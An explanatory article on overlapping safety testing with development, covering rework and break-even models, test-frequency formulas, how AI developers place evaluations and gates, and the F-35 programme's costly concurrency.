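# Running safety testing in parallel with development: schedule compression and rework risk

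## What does it mean to run safety testing in parallel with development?

Safety testing is the work of finding out whether a product could hurt someone. In the textbook order, engineers settle the design and testers then examine the product. Developers of aircraft, software and AI models often start testing while the design is still changing, to save time. Researchers in product development call this *overlap*. In defence procurement the term is *concurrency*, which usually covers manufacturing too. *Joint Strike Fighter* (Sullivan, 2012), a US Government Accountability Office statement to Congress, uses the word for the overlap of development, testing and production. Overlap is one way to shorten a project's calendar, which is called *schedule compression*. The other is to give a stage less time.

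### One project, drawn twice

Running safety testing in parallel with development means that testers begin while the builders are still working. In a sequential project, the testers wait until the builders hand over a final design. If they then find a fault, the builders fix it and the testers repeat any tests the fix may have affected. Overlapping the two stages shortens the schedule by the length of the overlap, minus the time both teams later spend redoing work.

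*Rework* means redoing work that people thought was finished, and it includes the tests that have to follow a fix. In an example from *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development*, a toolmaker makes a mould exactly to specification, but the designers then change the product, and the mould has to be revised or remade. The rework is needed because the toolmaker relied on a drawing that was not final.

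Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017), in *A method for improving overlapping of testing and design*, call such a drawing preliminary information and trace the main risk of overlap to it. Preliminary information can pass in either direction between building and testing. Testers may start on an unfinished design and have to repeat tests when it changes. Designers may also start on the next version before testing of the current one is finished, and some of their work may be wasted. Some rework would happen in any order, since tests find faults that have to be fixed, but overlap adds rework caused only by starting too soon.

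Tahera and colleagues also distinguish between how design and testing produce information, which most earlier writing on overlap had not done. Design narrows a dimension from a range towards a final value, whereas testing may reveal a flaw that nobody was looking for. Engineers can therefore often use a half-finished drawing as a fair guide to the finished one, but from a half-finished endurance test they learn little more than that nothing has broken yet.

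An overlapped plan rests on the assumption that what the testers examine now will not later change in ways that matter to the test. Repainting a pump doesn't invalidate last month's pressure test, but making its casing thinner does. Engineers can usually tell which changes matter because they drew the parts and know what each one does. This is harder with an AI model. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a large network, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood and notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. A developer that trains a tested model further therefore cannot easily tell which of the old results still hold. Test results from one version that a developer uses to vouch for a later one are *carried-over evidence*. Their value depends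 on what changed in between, and often the developer can only determine it by testing again.

### Early testing, shortened testing, early commitment

Talk of "parallel" testing tends to run together three practices, and a developer can adopt any one of them without the others.

*Early testing* means starting tests before the design is final. On its own, it risks wasting the testers' time and budget, since they may spend weeks on a version that the developer later discards. It doesn't replace the final tests, and it endangers people only if the developer drops or cuts back those tests because of the early results.

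A developer can also shorten the schedule by giving testers less time. This practice, *shortened testing*, doesn't require development and testing to overlap, so a team that works in strict sequence can still use it to meet a date. Its harm is the hardest to see, because the schedule shrinks by exactly the time removed and the skipped tests can't reveal faults that would require rework. The people who later use the product bear the risk.

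*Early commitment* means acting as though test results were good before they are in: starting production, announcing a launch date, letting staff use the product. It causes trouble when there is a *late finding*, a fault that testers discover after the developer has built other work or commitments on the faulty part. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, describes the effects on weapons programmes. A serious fault may stop production while the manufacturer changes the design and modifies the units it has already made. Even a minor fault may need correcting in each of those units, which is often slow and expensive. The disruption can make a programme take longer than it would have with no overlap. Sullivan adds that starting production before tests have shown the design to be mature makes further design changes more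 likely.

Committing to a product before testing is finished puts money at risk first, and then time. It also puts safety at risk when the product is already in use, because a pilot who flies a half-tested aircraft is exposed to its faults from the first flight. Announcing a launch date can do harm less directly, by giving the company a reason to interpret a doubtful result leniently.

In defence, the term "concurrency" is closely tied to early commitment. Glass measures it as the share of a weapon's initial operational testing (trials under realistic conditions of use) that the programme plans to complete after the government has authorised production. By that measure, a programme that starts testing early and finishes before production is authorised has no concurrency. Evidence that concurrent weapons programmes went badly is therefore mainly evidence about early commitment, and much less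 about early testing. The two practices often occur together, though, and Glass observes that compressed schedules often leave concurrent programmes little time to deal with problems that tests reveal late.

### Where tests fit in the making of an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the stages of an AI model's development in order but notes that they often overlap in practice. In *pre-training*, developers train a neural network on a very large amount of text, images or other data, which gives it broad knowledge and produces a base model. In *post-training*, they shape the base model's behaviour by training it on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They then combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, software tools, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. *Safeguards*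 are protections such as refusal training, which changes the model itself, and classifiers (programs that label text as harmful or harmless) and monitoring, which operate outside it. *Internal deployment* is use of the model inside the company, before public release or without one. *Release* makes the model available to customers or the public, and updates usually follow.

A model changes continually during training, so testers need a *checkpoint*, a fixed copy of the model saved at one point. The most important version to test is the *release candidate*, the exact model, safeguards and settings that the developer intends to release.

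| Stage | Where a safety test can go | What may still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | On checkpoints during the run, or on the base model at its end | Most of the model's behaviour, since post-training is still to come |
| Post-training | On successive checkpoints, between rounds of training | Skills and refusals, with every further round |
| Adding safeguards | On the model alone, and on the model together with its filters and monitors | Filter settings, tools, the access that users get |
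| Internal deployment | Before staff get access, and through monitoring while they use it | The model itself, if training continues |
| Release | On the release candidate, before launch | Whatever later updates alter |

During post-training, developers typically alternate between training and tests until the results meet their specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They differ in how they use the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model) says that the company generally evaluates several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate's capabilities and the trend leading up to it. The early results provide context, but the candidate still gets its own tests. Other commitments are less specific about timing. *Evaluating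 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to repeat evaluations as a model "nears or completes training", and gives the promise no credit for frequency because it sets no interval.

Testers also have to choose between versions that exist at the same time. A *helpful-only* model is one that developers have post-trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside organisations early checkpoints before release, and letting those that test for cyber and biological dangers try models both with and without safety measures. Testing a helpful-only model shows what an attacker could get out of the system after defeating every safeguard, while testing the full system shows how hard the safeguards are to defeat. With these two tests, the developer can tell which result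 a change affects. Swapping one filter for another, for example, makes the full-system result out of date but leaves the helpful-only result valid.

When something does change, developers usually run a *regression test*, which repeats an earlier test to check that what worked before still works. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used such tests to make sure that the new model withstands jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods. Regression tests can only look for known faults, so they give no assurance about new weaknesses introduced by the change.

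*Qualification testing* comes at the end of development and consists of the formal tests that show a design meets its requirements before it is accepted for use. Tahera and colleagues describe a diesel engine manufacturer that runs its mandatory compliance tests in the last phase before production. The closest equivalent in AI is the final evaluation of the release candidate, but it is only partly similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that risk management in AI remains largely voluntary, so the company taking the test has usually written the requirements too.

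These tests can delay work only if somebody has agreed beforehand that they will. That agreement is a *gate*, a decision point that work may not pass until stated evidence exists. Tahera and colleagues describe strict gates, which forbid further design until the earlier work is final, and flexible gates, which let tasks overlap; companies may be flexible at the concept stage, where they can still catch mistakes later, and strict near production. OpenAI set a gate for GPT-6 Astra by running "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether the model keeps to what its developers intend, before internal use. It then restricted deployment for a period before giving more staff access.

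*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) imagines a government-led effort to build highly capable general AI. It would put gates much earlier: before pre-training, after pre-training, before internal deployment, and before each grant of new permissions to the model. (It calls these gates "checkpoints", but doesn't mean saved copies of the model.) At each gate, the technical team would have to give a board a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. The paper argues that a catastrophic loss of control could in theory occur at any point in development, and becomes more likely as the model grows more powerful and gains permissions. If that is right, internal deployment is an early commitment that puts people at risk, and a gate at public release comes too late to cover it.

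*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases for AI alignment mostly address the decision to release, whereas in aerospace the safety argument continues throughout development and testing is one step among many. Relying on a single late safety check looks even weaker for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that agents make development, testing and deployment harder to separate, and that tests before deployment are a poor guide to what agents will do in use.

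### Why developers overlap at all

Competition is the usual reason given for running testing in parallel with development. In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997) start from the pressure on manufacturers to bring out new and better products ever faster, but warn that badly managed overlap can raise costs and lower quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds similar pressure among AI developers and says the pace can push them to put speed ahead of risk management.

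Idle capacity also costs money. Glass notes that a shorter programme carries less overhead and that a continuous one keeps its workforce together. AI developers have the same problem with computers, since a cluster of specialised chips is expensive even when it is idle while testers finish. Overlap can also be unplanned. Tahera and colleagues describe test prototypes that arrive late, so designers have to begin the next version without the results because its parts take so long to procure.

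The best safety reason for running tests in parallel with development is that they reveal problems early. *In Praise Of Concurrency*, a defence of the practice from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, argues that overlapping phases create a feedback loop in which production problems come to light while engineers can still design them out. This applies at least as strongly to safety faults. The argument supports starting tests early but not shortening them, and it supports early commitment to production only where production itself exposes the fault.

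Other motives have little to do with learning. Glass mentions managers who want to be around when the product arrives, and contractors who want the government to commit production money sooner. Glass also sees an advantage in tight schedules, because they discourage design changes and so keep a programme stable and its cost down. But such schedules also discourage the changes that testers ask for because the product is unsafe.

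## When does overlapping save time, and when does rework cancel the saving?

Overlap saves time when it shortens the schedule by more than the resulting rework lengthens it. Much of the later research on when this happens starts from *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*. In it, Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney set out the conditions under which different kinds of overlap make sense, going beyond the common advice to overlap as much as possible. They apply these conditions to the development of electronic pagers and car doors.

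### How fast the design settles, and what a change costs

The model describes a pair of stages by two properties. *Evolution* is how quickly the information from the earlier stage approaches its final form. *Sensitivity* is how much work in the later stage has to be redone when that information changes. When testers work alongside developers, design is usually the earlier stage and testing the later one. A pump casing evolves fast if engineers settle its thickness in the first week, while the pump's control software evolves slowly if they rewrite it until the last day. A ten-minute pressure check has low sensitivity because testers can repeat it quickly, while a three-month endurance run has high sensitivity.

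*Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities* (Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann, 2006) summarises the advice for each of the four combinations. The safety tests in the table are illustrations, not cases from either paper.

| The design settles | A change costs the testers | Advice | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly | Little | Start on preliminary information, and finalise the design early as well | Fire-test a seat fabric as soon as designers choose it |
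| Slowly | Little | Start on preliminary information and repeat the work as it changes | Run an automatic software check every night |
| Quickly | A lot | Finalise the design early, then start | Settle the shape of a car's frame, then crash it |
| Slowly | A lot | Split the stages into smaller parts and look for some that can overlap | Endurance-test a finished fuel pump, but wait with the whole engine |

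Overlap is safest where the design settles quickly and changes cost little, and least promising where it settles slowly and changes cost a lot.

Bogus and her co-authors interviewed 16 designers and managers who worked on roads, water treatment plants and building systems, and asked, in effect, what makes a piece of work sensitive. They found that work is sensitive when it sits close to a limit, depends heavily on one input, or can't be separated from the rest of the system by designers. All three causes apply to safety tests. For example, a beam that passes its load test by 2% may fail after a small design change, but one with half its strength to spare probably won't.

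Designers can exploit this by building in a margin. Highway engineers who don't yet know how much water a drain must carry can specify a larger pipe than they expect to need, and start work. Bogus and colleagues warn that if the pipe still turns out to be too small, the redesign cancels the whole time saving. Testers have a similar option. Polosky and Garcia (2007), in *Microsystem Product Development*, describe *margin testing*, in which engineers load a component beyond its normal conditions to learn how robust it is. A wide margin should also help an early test result stay valid through more of the later changes, though Polosky and Garcia don't present margin testing as a way to overlap.

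Freezing the design early protects a test more directly, because it prevents changes that would void the result. But it also prevents improvements, and the frozen criteria may prove unworkable, so that work based on them has to be redone anyway. A safety test may also show that the frozen design is dangerous, and running it serves little purpose if managers won't lift the freeze in response.

The statistical evidence is thin but supports the theory. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities* (1999) analyzes data on 140 completed projects in the electronics industries and reports that projects gain more from overlap when they can resolve uncertainty early. Teams that resolve uncertainty early may also be better run in other ways.

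### A worked example

Suppose development takes 10 weeks and testing takes 6. In sequence, the project takes 16 weeks. If testers start at the beginning of week 7, the two stages overlap by 4 weeks and the project ends after week 12.

That holds only if the early tests remain valid. The developers keep changing the design until the end of week 10, and one of those changes may invalidate the tests. If the probability of this is *p*, and the testers then need another six weeks to repeat everything, the expected length of the project is 12 + 6*p* weeks. Overlap stops saving time on average when this reaches 16 weeks, at *p* = 2/3.

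If a change costs ten weeks, say four of redesign and six of testing, the expected length is 12 + 10*p* and overlap stops paying at *p* = 0.4. In general:

**break-even probability = weeks saved by overlapping ÷ weeks lost if the early work is void**

In *Product development timing and cost analysis using information flow modeling*, Carrascosa builds a fuller model from the same two factors, the probability of a change and its impact.

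The six-week loss depends on when the testers learn that their results are void. If they learn at the end of week 10, they can start again in week 11 and finish at the end of week 16, as they would have if they had tested after development. They lose four weeks of effort, but the project finishes no later. It reaches 18 weeks only because they complete the old tests before anyone realises the results no longer apply. Slow communication can therefore delay a project that would otherwise have lost no time. The same delay can happen when developers cannot tell which old results a change affects, as is often the case with AI.

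*Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* shows the effect of slow communication in a simulation based on a mobile phone project, with designers in Shanghai and toolmakers more than 1,000 kilometres away in Shenzhen. When the two teams could coordinate a full set of changes in less than 15 days, the project finished soonest if the toolmakers began at once. When coordination took 25 days, it finished soonest if they waited until day 16. Starting before then increased rework and lengthened the project.

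At *p* = 0.25, overlapping cuts the expected length of the project from 16 weeks to 13.5, but this average can mislead because no project takes 13.5 weeks. Three in four take 12 weeks and one in four takes 18, two weeks more than it would have taken without overlap. A company with forty such projects can plan around the average, but a company with only one has to be able to survive an 18-week project.

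A longer overlap also raises *p* because, as Bogus and colleagues point out, the sooner the later stage begins, the less certain its information is. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* grows with the square of the overlap and is 0.25 at four weeks. If rework would add ten weeks, a three-week overlap saves about 1.6 weeks on average, a four-week overlap saves 1.5, and a six-week overlap saves less than half a week. The potential loss also grows if other people build on the untested design in the meantime, as they did when the F-35 fighter went into production before testing was complete.

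### The fault that was there all along

So far the example has included only the harm that early testing can do, but early testing can also shorten a project by revealing problems sooner. Suppose the design has contained a fault from the start, the first week of testing reveals it, and the developers need three weeks to fix it.

If testing follows development, the testers find the fault in week 11. The developers fix it in weeks 12 to 14, and a full round of tests then runs to the end of week 20. If testing overlaps with development, the testers find the fault in week 7, and the developers can fix it in weeks 8 to 10 alongside their remaining work. Even if the testers then discard all their work and restart in week 11, they finish at the end of week 16.

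If *q* is the probability that a design has such a fault, overlap now saves time on average as long as *p* is below 2/3 divided by (1 − *q*). When *q* is 1/4, that limit rises from 0.67 to 0.89. When *q* is 1/3, it reaches 1, so overlap cannot lose time on average, however often the design changes.

The result holds only if the developers have enough spare capacity to fix the fault while they finish the design, and the fault appears early in the tests. If it appears only in the sixth week of an endurance run, the testers find it in week 12, after development has ended. That is still four weeks sooner than with sequential testing, but the fix no longer fits within the planned schedule.

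### What a fixed launch date does

In these calculations, the finishing date can move. If the date is fixed, any lost weeks have to come out of the remaining work, which is usually testing. The table shows how much of the final six-week test the team can complete on a valid version before launch.

| What happens | Finish without a deadline: in sequence / overlapped | Launch after week 12, overlapped | Launch after week 16, in sequence | Launch after week 16, overlapped |
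|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disturbs the tests | Week 16 / week 12 | 6 of 6 weeks | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Later changes void the early tests | Week 16 / week 18 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Testing reveals a fault present from the start | Week 20 / week 16 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

If the company uses the overlap to promise a launch after week 12, the average length of 13.5 weeks is no longer a useful measure. At *p* = 0.25, one project in four has no valid test results at its launch date, and the company must either miss the date or release an untested product. Finding an old fault in week 7 is also too late to keep the date safely, because only two weeks remain to test the repaired design.

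If the company keeps week 16 as its promised date, the overlap gives it four weeks in reserve, enough to retest fully after an early finding and to do most of the retesting when a later change voids the results. A team that works in sequence to the same date has no reserve, and if it finds an old fault in week 11, it has only two weeks for a six-week test. So whether overlap makes the product safer or more dangerous can depend on what the company does with the weeks it expects to save.

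*Performance of Coupled Product Development Activities with a Deadline* (Joglekar, Whitney and colleagues, 2002) compares sequential, concurrent and overlapped strategies by the performance a team can achieve before a set date. Working to a fixed deadline is closer to how many companies operate, though "performance" need not include safety.

Tahera, Eckert and Earl note in *Optimizing Overlap between Testing and Design in Engineering Product Development Processes* that existing studies advise against overlapping testing with redesign when the test results may have a large effect on the redesign. A company with slow suppliers and long tests may have to overlap them anyway to meet a delivery date. The same researchers warn in *Integrating physical and virtual testing to improve confidence in product design* that the company's designers may then carry a fault into the next version.

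Which tests a team cuts under a deadline also matters. Tahera, Earl and Eckert describe companies that reduce tests of the complete system at the end of a project, when time and money are short. These tests are the easiest to reduce because they come last. Cutting subsystem tests carries less risk, because the system tests can still catch faults that the skipped tests would have found. After the system tests, users are the next people who could find a fault.

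### The rework cycle

The worked example has one fault or one disruptive change, but real projects have many, and repairs can go wrong. Cooper modelled this process, the *rework cycle*, in 1980, and researchers including Ford and Sterman later built on it. In the cycle, people complete tasks, some with unnoticed faults. When later work or testing reveals the faults, the tasks return to the queue and people redo them, sometimes wrongly.

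If a team does each task correctly 80% of the time, its first pass through a 100-task project leaves 20 tasks wrong. It repeats those 20 and gets 4 wrong, then repeats the 4, and so on. The total is 100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 attempts. At 60%, the project would take about 167 attempts. The simulated phone project used 55% for the quality of the design work, which implies about 182.

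A plan that allows for 100 attempts will therefore overrun even if everyone works at the expected speed. It will also appear to be on schedule for a long time. If the team completes 20 tasks a week, its manager can report after five weeks that all 100 are done, even though 20 of them are wrong. This *false progress* lasts until someone looks for the faults. A manager who announces a launch date in week 5 is counting those 20 tasks as finished when the team still has to redo them.

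The figure of 125 is optimistic because it is based on the assumption that a fault spoils only the task that contains it. In the phone simulation, each correction also damages work the toolmakers have already completed in the later stage, in proportion to that stage's sensitivity and the amount of work completed. The same correction therefore does more damage the later it comes, which is a strong reason to test early.

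Rework can also pass back and forth between teams. *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity* (Schlick and Demissie, 2011) describes Smith and Eppinger's standard model, in which a table of numbers gives the new work that each task creates for every other task. Multiplying one period's remaining work by this table gives the next period's remaining work.

Suppose there are only two teams, and each week of testing creates half a week of redesign, while each week of redesign creates 0.8 weeks of retesting. Each round of testing is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as long as the one before. Six weeks of testing lead to 2.4 more, then 0.96, and the total testing time approaches ten weeks. If the two numbers multiply to 1 or more, the cycle of redesign and retesting never finishes, and the project ends only when someone changes the design approach, accepts the remaining faults or gives up.

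Even a project that will eventually finish can be hard to assess while it is under way. Schlick and Demissie describe *design churn*, in which progress swings irregularly between ahead of schedule and behind it. They quote a product development manager at a car maker as saying "We just churn and chase our tails", which went on until somebody admitted that they would miss the launch date. In *Information Hiding in Product Development*, Whitney, Eppinger and colleagues (2002) trace churn to information hidden by dividing a project between local and system-level teams, and note that the swings make it hard to judge whether the schedule is slipping.

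In *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows*, Sadik, Joublin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 104 members of 14 student teams that built rovers for a European competition in 2025. Many teams estimated that rework took up 20–40% of their time in design, development, integration and testing. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) reported work returning from testing to design. Too little early testing was the most commonly named cause of delay, cited by 65.4% of respondents.

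These are the recollections of students, many of them inexperienced, and people who have just found a fault late will naturally wish they had tested sooner. The survey also shows how false progress can arise. Most teams tracked their tasks through informal updates, only 13% of respondents mentioned online task boards, and some complained that nobody had defined when a task was done.

### How often to test

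If late discovery is so expensive, a team might want to test constantly. But tests cost money, and some take the product out of the developers' hands. Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, find that in a simple form of their model the best number of tests is

**√(avoidable cost ÷ cost of one test)**

where the avoidable cost is, roughly, the extra redesign that earlier discovery could have prevented. A simplified derivation shows where the square root comes from. Let *A* be the avoidable cost if the team tests only once, and *c* the cost of a test. With *n* evenly spaced tests, faults wait about 1/*n* as long for discovery, so the cost of late discovery falls to about *A*/*n*, while the tests cost *nc*. The sum *A*/*n* + *nc* is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives *n* = √(*A*/*c*).

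If the avoidable cost is £900,000 and each test costs £100,000, running three tests gives the lowest total cost, £600,000, compared with £1 million for a single test. If the price of a test falls to £25,000, the best number rises to six. The best number is inversely proportional to the square root of the price, so tests must become four times cheaper before it pays to run twice as many.

The formula treats the tests as alike, but Thomke and Bell also include *fidelity*, how closely a test reproduces the real product and its use, in their fuller model. They find that the best choice depends on how the tests relate to one another. If each test refines the one before, a later and more realistic test will catch most of what a crude early one would have, and the money is better spent on a few high-fidelity tests. Measuring drag on a wind-tunnel model and then on a full-size prototype is fairly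 close to this case. If the tests find different problems independently, as a fire test and a software audit nearly do, a larger number of cheaper tests may work better.

Tests help a development team only if the results arrive in time to act on them. Polosky and Garcia, who developed microscopic mechanical devices at Sandia National Laboratories, recommend at least three complete builds before production, each followed by testing, a failure analysis and a review of the requirements. When a programme falls behind, they write, the builds start to overlap, and engineers begin refining the next design before they have tested the last one and found out why it failed. The schedule still includes three builds, but the team learns much less from them than it should.

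### One test at a time, or several at once

A team with many tests to run must also decide whether to run them at the same time. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, study this choice for a team that wants to find the best of several candidate designs. "Parallel" here means testing several candidates at once, whether or not development has finished.

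Testing candidates in parallel gives an answer sooner, but testing them one at a time usually takes fewer tests because the team can stop when it finds the right one. Suppose there are four equally likely candidates, each test takes a week, and each week of delay costs £100,000. If a test costs £10,000, testing all four at once costs £140,000 including the delay, while testing them one by one costs £275,000 on average. If a test costs £300,000, testing all four at once costs £1.3 million, while testing them one by one costs £1 million on average.

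In general, with *N* equally likely candidates, the team should test them all together if a test costs less than 1/*N* of the cost of the delay, one by one if it costs more than about (*N* + 1)/2 times the cost of the delay, and in batches if it falls between those limits. Costly tests are therefore better run in sequence, and slow tests in parallel. A new technique such as computer simulation can shift the choice in either direction, because it usually makes tests both cheaper and faster.

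The model assumes that exactly one candidate is best, that the test identifies it with certainty, and that every plan produces a final design of the same quality. Loch and colleagues then relax the assumption of certainty. In their 1999 working paper, less reliable tests make parallel testing more attractive, because the team learns less from each result and needs more rounds. According to the abstract of the version published in 2001, *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, less reliable tests make parallel testing less attractive. Because the two versions contradict each other, it would be unwise to base a testing plan on either.

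Safety testers usually test one design for several hazards rather than choose between candidates, but part of the reasoning still applies. If the result of a toxicity test would not affect the fire test, a team in a hurry can run both at once. If failing the toxicity test would mean changing the material and repeating the fire test, it may be better to wait for the toxicity result first, especially when the fire test is expensive.

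The number of tests needed also depends on how the parts of a product affect one another. In an example from the working paper, a door has three possible closing mechanisms and two possible locks. If the mechanism and the lock work independently, five tests cover all the options. If each affects the other, the team needs to test all six combinations. The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes about 500 tries to open if every dial clicks at its correct setting, but around 50 billion billion if only the full combination gives a signal.

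Independent parts also preserve earlier test evidence, because changing one part leaves the tests of the others valid. But Loch and colleagues warn that much of the benefit disappears if even one function depends on all the parts, and safety often does. *Testing in the incremental design and development of complex products* (Tahera, Wynn and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of a NASA database application in which varying one factor at a time revealed 67% of the flaws, testing every pair of factors revealed 93%, and testing every set of three revealed 98%. A team that retests only the part it changed could miss the kind of faults that the single-factor tests missed.

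### What the models leave out

Most of the theory of overlap comes from pairs of stages such as designing a phone and making its moulds. The moulds depend on the design, but making them isn't meant to expose faults in it, whereas testing is meant to find faults in the earlier stage. The phone simulation leaves out the possibility that a later stage finds such faults, and its author suggests adding it in later work. Such models are therefore likely to undervalue early tests, because they include the work of redoing those tests but not the faults they catch.

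To use the models, a planner also has to estimate *p* before the project begins. A team that has built many similar engines may have records to estimate it from, but a team with a new kind of product has to guess, and the people guessing may be the ones who want the earlier date. The planner can instead calculate the break-even probability first and then judge whether *p* is plausibly below it, since a claim that *p* is under 2/3 is easier to defend than a claim that it is 0.25.

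A more serious omission is harm to third parties. The break-even rule measures only time. Loch and colleagues count the costs of testing and delay, and hold design quality constant. The phone simulation assumes that the company corrects every error before launch, so it cannot represent a product that goes on sale with a fault. In the worked example, the project whose early tests turned out to be void finishes after week 18 if the company repeats them, but after week 12 if it relies on the old results. Under the break-even rule, relying on the old results saves six weeks.

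Tahera and colleagues describe an account of testing that divides the cost of quality into running the tests, correcting the faults they find, and dealing with the faults they miss. But a company that minimises this total will count missed faults only by what it pays in repairs, refunds or damages, so it will leave out the harm to an injured user who never sues.

In the example above, the company faced an avoidable cost of £900,000 and did best with three tests. Suppose late discovery would also do £7.2 million of harm to people outside the company, and that earlier tests would reduce this harm in the same way. The avoidable cost is then £8.1 million, and Thomke and Bell's formula gives nine as the best number of tests. If the company counts only its own costs, it will still stop at three.

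## What happened when aircraft and rockets were tested while they were still being developed?

The F-35 is probably the best-documented case of a customer buying a product in quantity before testers knew whether it worked. Lockheed Martin began developing this American fighter aircraft, also called the Joint Strike Fighter, in October 2001. It has three versions: one for ordinary runways, one for aircraft carriers, and one that takes off from short runways and lands vertically. The US Defense Department bought its first two production aircraft in 2007, when testers had completed less than 1% of the planned flight tests.

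### The F-35: 90 aircraft and 5% of the tests

In 2009 the department hoped to renew its fighter fleet sooner by bringing forward the purchase of 169 aircraft, according to Sullivan's review of the programme for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The department might then own 360 aircraft, at an estimated cost of $57 billion, before developmental flight testing ended. This testing checks a design against its specification and comes before operational testing.

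In late 2007 the department also reduced the number of test aircraft and test flights. It planned to verify 83% of the F-35's capabilities with laboratory simulators, a flying test bed and desk studies, and the other 17% with flight tests. Sullivan objected that nobody had yet shown that simulation could replace so much flight testing. Lockheed Martin had delivered only 2 of the 13 test aircraft.

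The table compares the 2009 plan with the figures Sullivan gave Congress in March 2012, when those for 2013 onwards were still forecasts.

| Fiscal year | Aircraft bought, 2009 plan | Flight tests done, 2009 plan | Aircraft bought, 2012 figures | Flight tests done, 2012 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 62 | 9% | 58 | 1% |
| 2011 | 132 | 34% | 90 | 5% |
| 2012 | 241 | 62% | 121 | 17% |
| 2013 | 360 | 88% | 150 | 32% |
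| 2014 | 506 | 100% | 179 | 52% |
| 2017 | – | – | 365 | 100% |

By 2012 the department had cut its purchases three years running. The original 2002 plan had it buying 194 aircraft in 2012, according to Sullivan, and it now intended to buy 31. But testing had slipped as well, so the cuts only made up for the delay. Under the 2012 plan the department would still own 365 aircraft by the end of developmental flight testing, almost exactly the number that had alarmed Sullivan in 2009.

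Testers had also done the easier work first. They had flown about a fifth of nearly 60,000 planned test points (specific measurements to be made in flight), mostly to check basic airworthiness. Even so, they found cracks in bulkheads and weak doors on an air inlet of the vertical-landing version. The carrier version needed a new tail hook. The pilot's helmet, which displays sensor and weapons data, had a jittery, delayed image and poor night vision, and the department was spending more than $80 million on a simpler helmet in case nobody could fix it. Testers had verified only 4% of the requirements for the mission systems, the sensors and communications that distinguish the F-35 from an ordinary aircraft.

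### What the retrofits cost

Sullivan reports an estimated cost of $373 million for correcting aircraft that Lockheed Martin had already built. He gives this both as the cost incurred in 2011 and as the total to date. The two may be nearly the same, since the first production aircraft arrived only in 2011. The cost averages about $6 million for each of the 63 aircraft in the first four production contracts.

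Ordinary overruns on those contracts cost the government more, an estimated $672 million, but the two sums are hard to separate because some of the overrun came from working design changes into aircraft still on the production line. The F-35 had more of these changes than a programme entering its sixth year of production should have. The government and the contractor also disagreed over who would pay for later retrofits, which delayed negotiations on the fifth contract.

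Defence officials had long acknowledged the overlap and maintained that the risks were manageable. In November 2011, however, internal reviewers found that the programme was still discovering problems at a rate more typical of an early design, and they had less confidence in the design than one would expect from the number of aircraft on order. They recommended "serious reconsideration of procurement and production planning". In February 2012 Frank Kendall, then the department's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice". The department cut another 179 aircraft from its near-term orders that month.

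The F-35 programme's attempt at a gate shows how easily one can fail. In January 2011 the Secretary of Defense put the vertical-landing version on probation for two years and limited purchases to three aircraft in 2011 and six in 2012. But nobody defined what the aircraft had to achieve to come off probation. The Secretary lifted the probation a year later, citing better performance and successful trials at sea. According to the programme office, engineers had fixed two of the five problems and had temporary fixes for the other three.

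Later official estimates of total retrofit costs were higher, but small compared with the price of the programme. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018), the programme office estimated the total cost of concurrency at $1.4 billion in June 2018, its lowest estimate since 2012. All 213 aircraft delivered by then needed retrofits, and the office expected to have bought more than 501 aircraft by the end of initial operational testing.

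The $1.4 billion estimate covers only changes to delivered aircraft. It is less than 1% of the roughly $163 billion by which the F-35's estimated acquisition cost rose between 2001 and 2012, but it leaves out disruption in the factory and years of delay. GAO considers high concurrency a major cause of the programme's cost growth, together with the decision to start development before the technology was ready. Nobody has separated the effects of the two. If testing had been finished before production began, the same immature technology would still have caused many of the same faults and probably delays, but far fewer finished aircraft would have needed repair.

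GAO found in 2018 that the department still planned to leave some of the programme's critical deficiencies unresolved until after its decision to begin full-rate production, although its own policy was to resolve them first. When GAO objected, the department agreed to resolve them before the decision.

### The same problem in the upgrade

The department completed the last phase of the original development programme in March 2024, more than a decade late. By then it was well into a modernisation called Block 4, which adds weapons, better radar and other capabilities. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes a similar history for Block 4. In 2018 the department planned to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026. It now plans to deliver fewer, by 2031 at the earliest. The last full cost estimate, from 2021, was $16.5 billion, up from $10.6 billion.

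Many of these capabilities depend on a $1.9 billion package of new computers and software called Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3. A supplier struggled to make the central processor because its design was immature, and the processors arrived late and defective. The software was also unstable, while Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft that needed the new processors and software.

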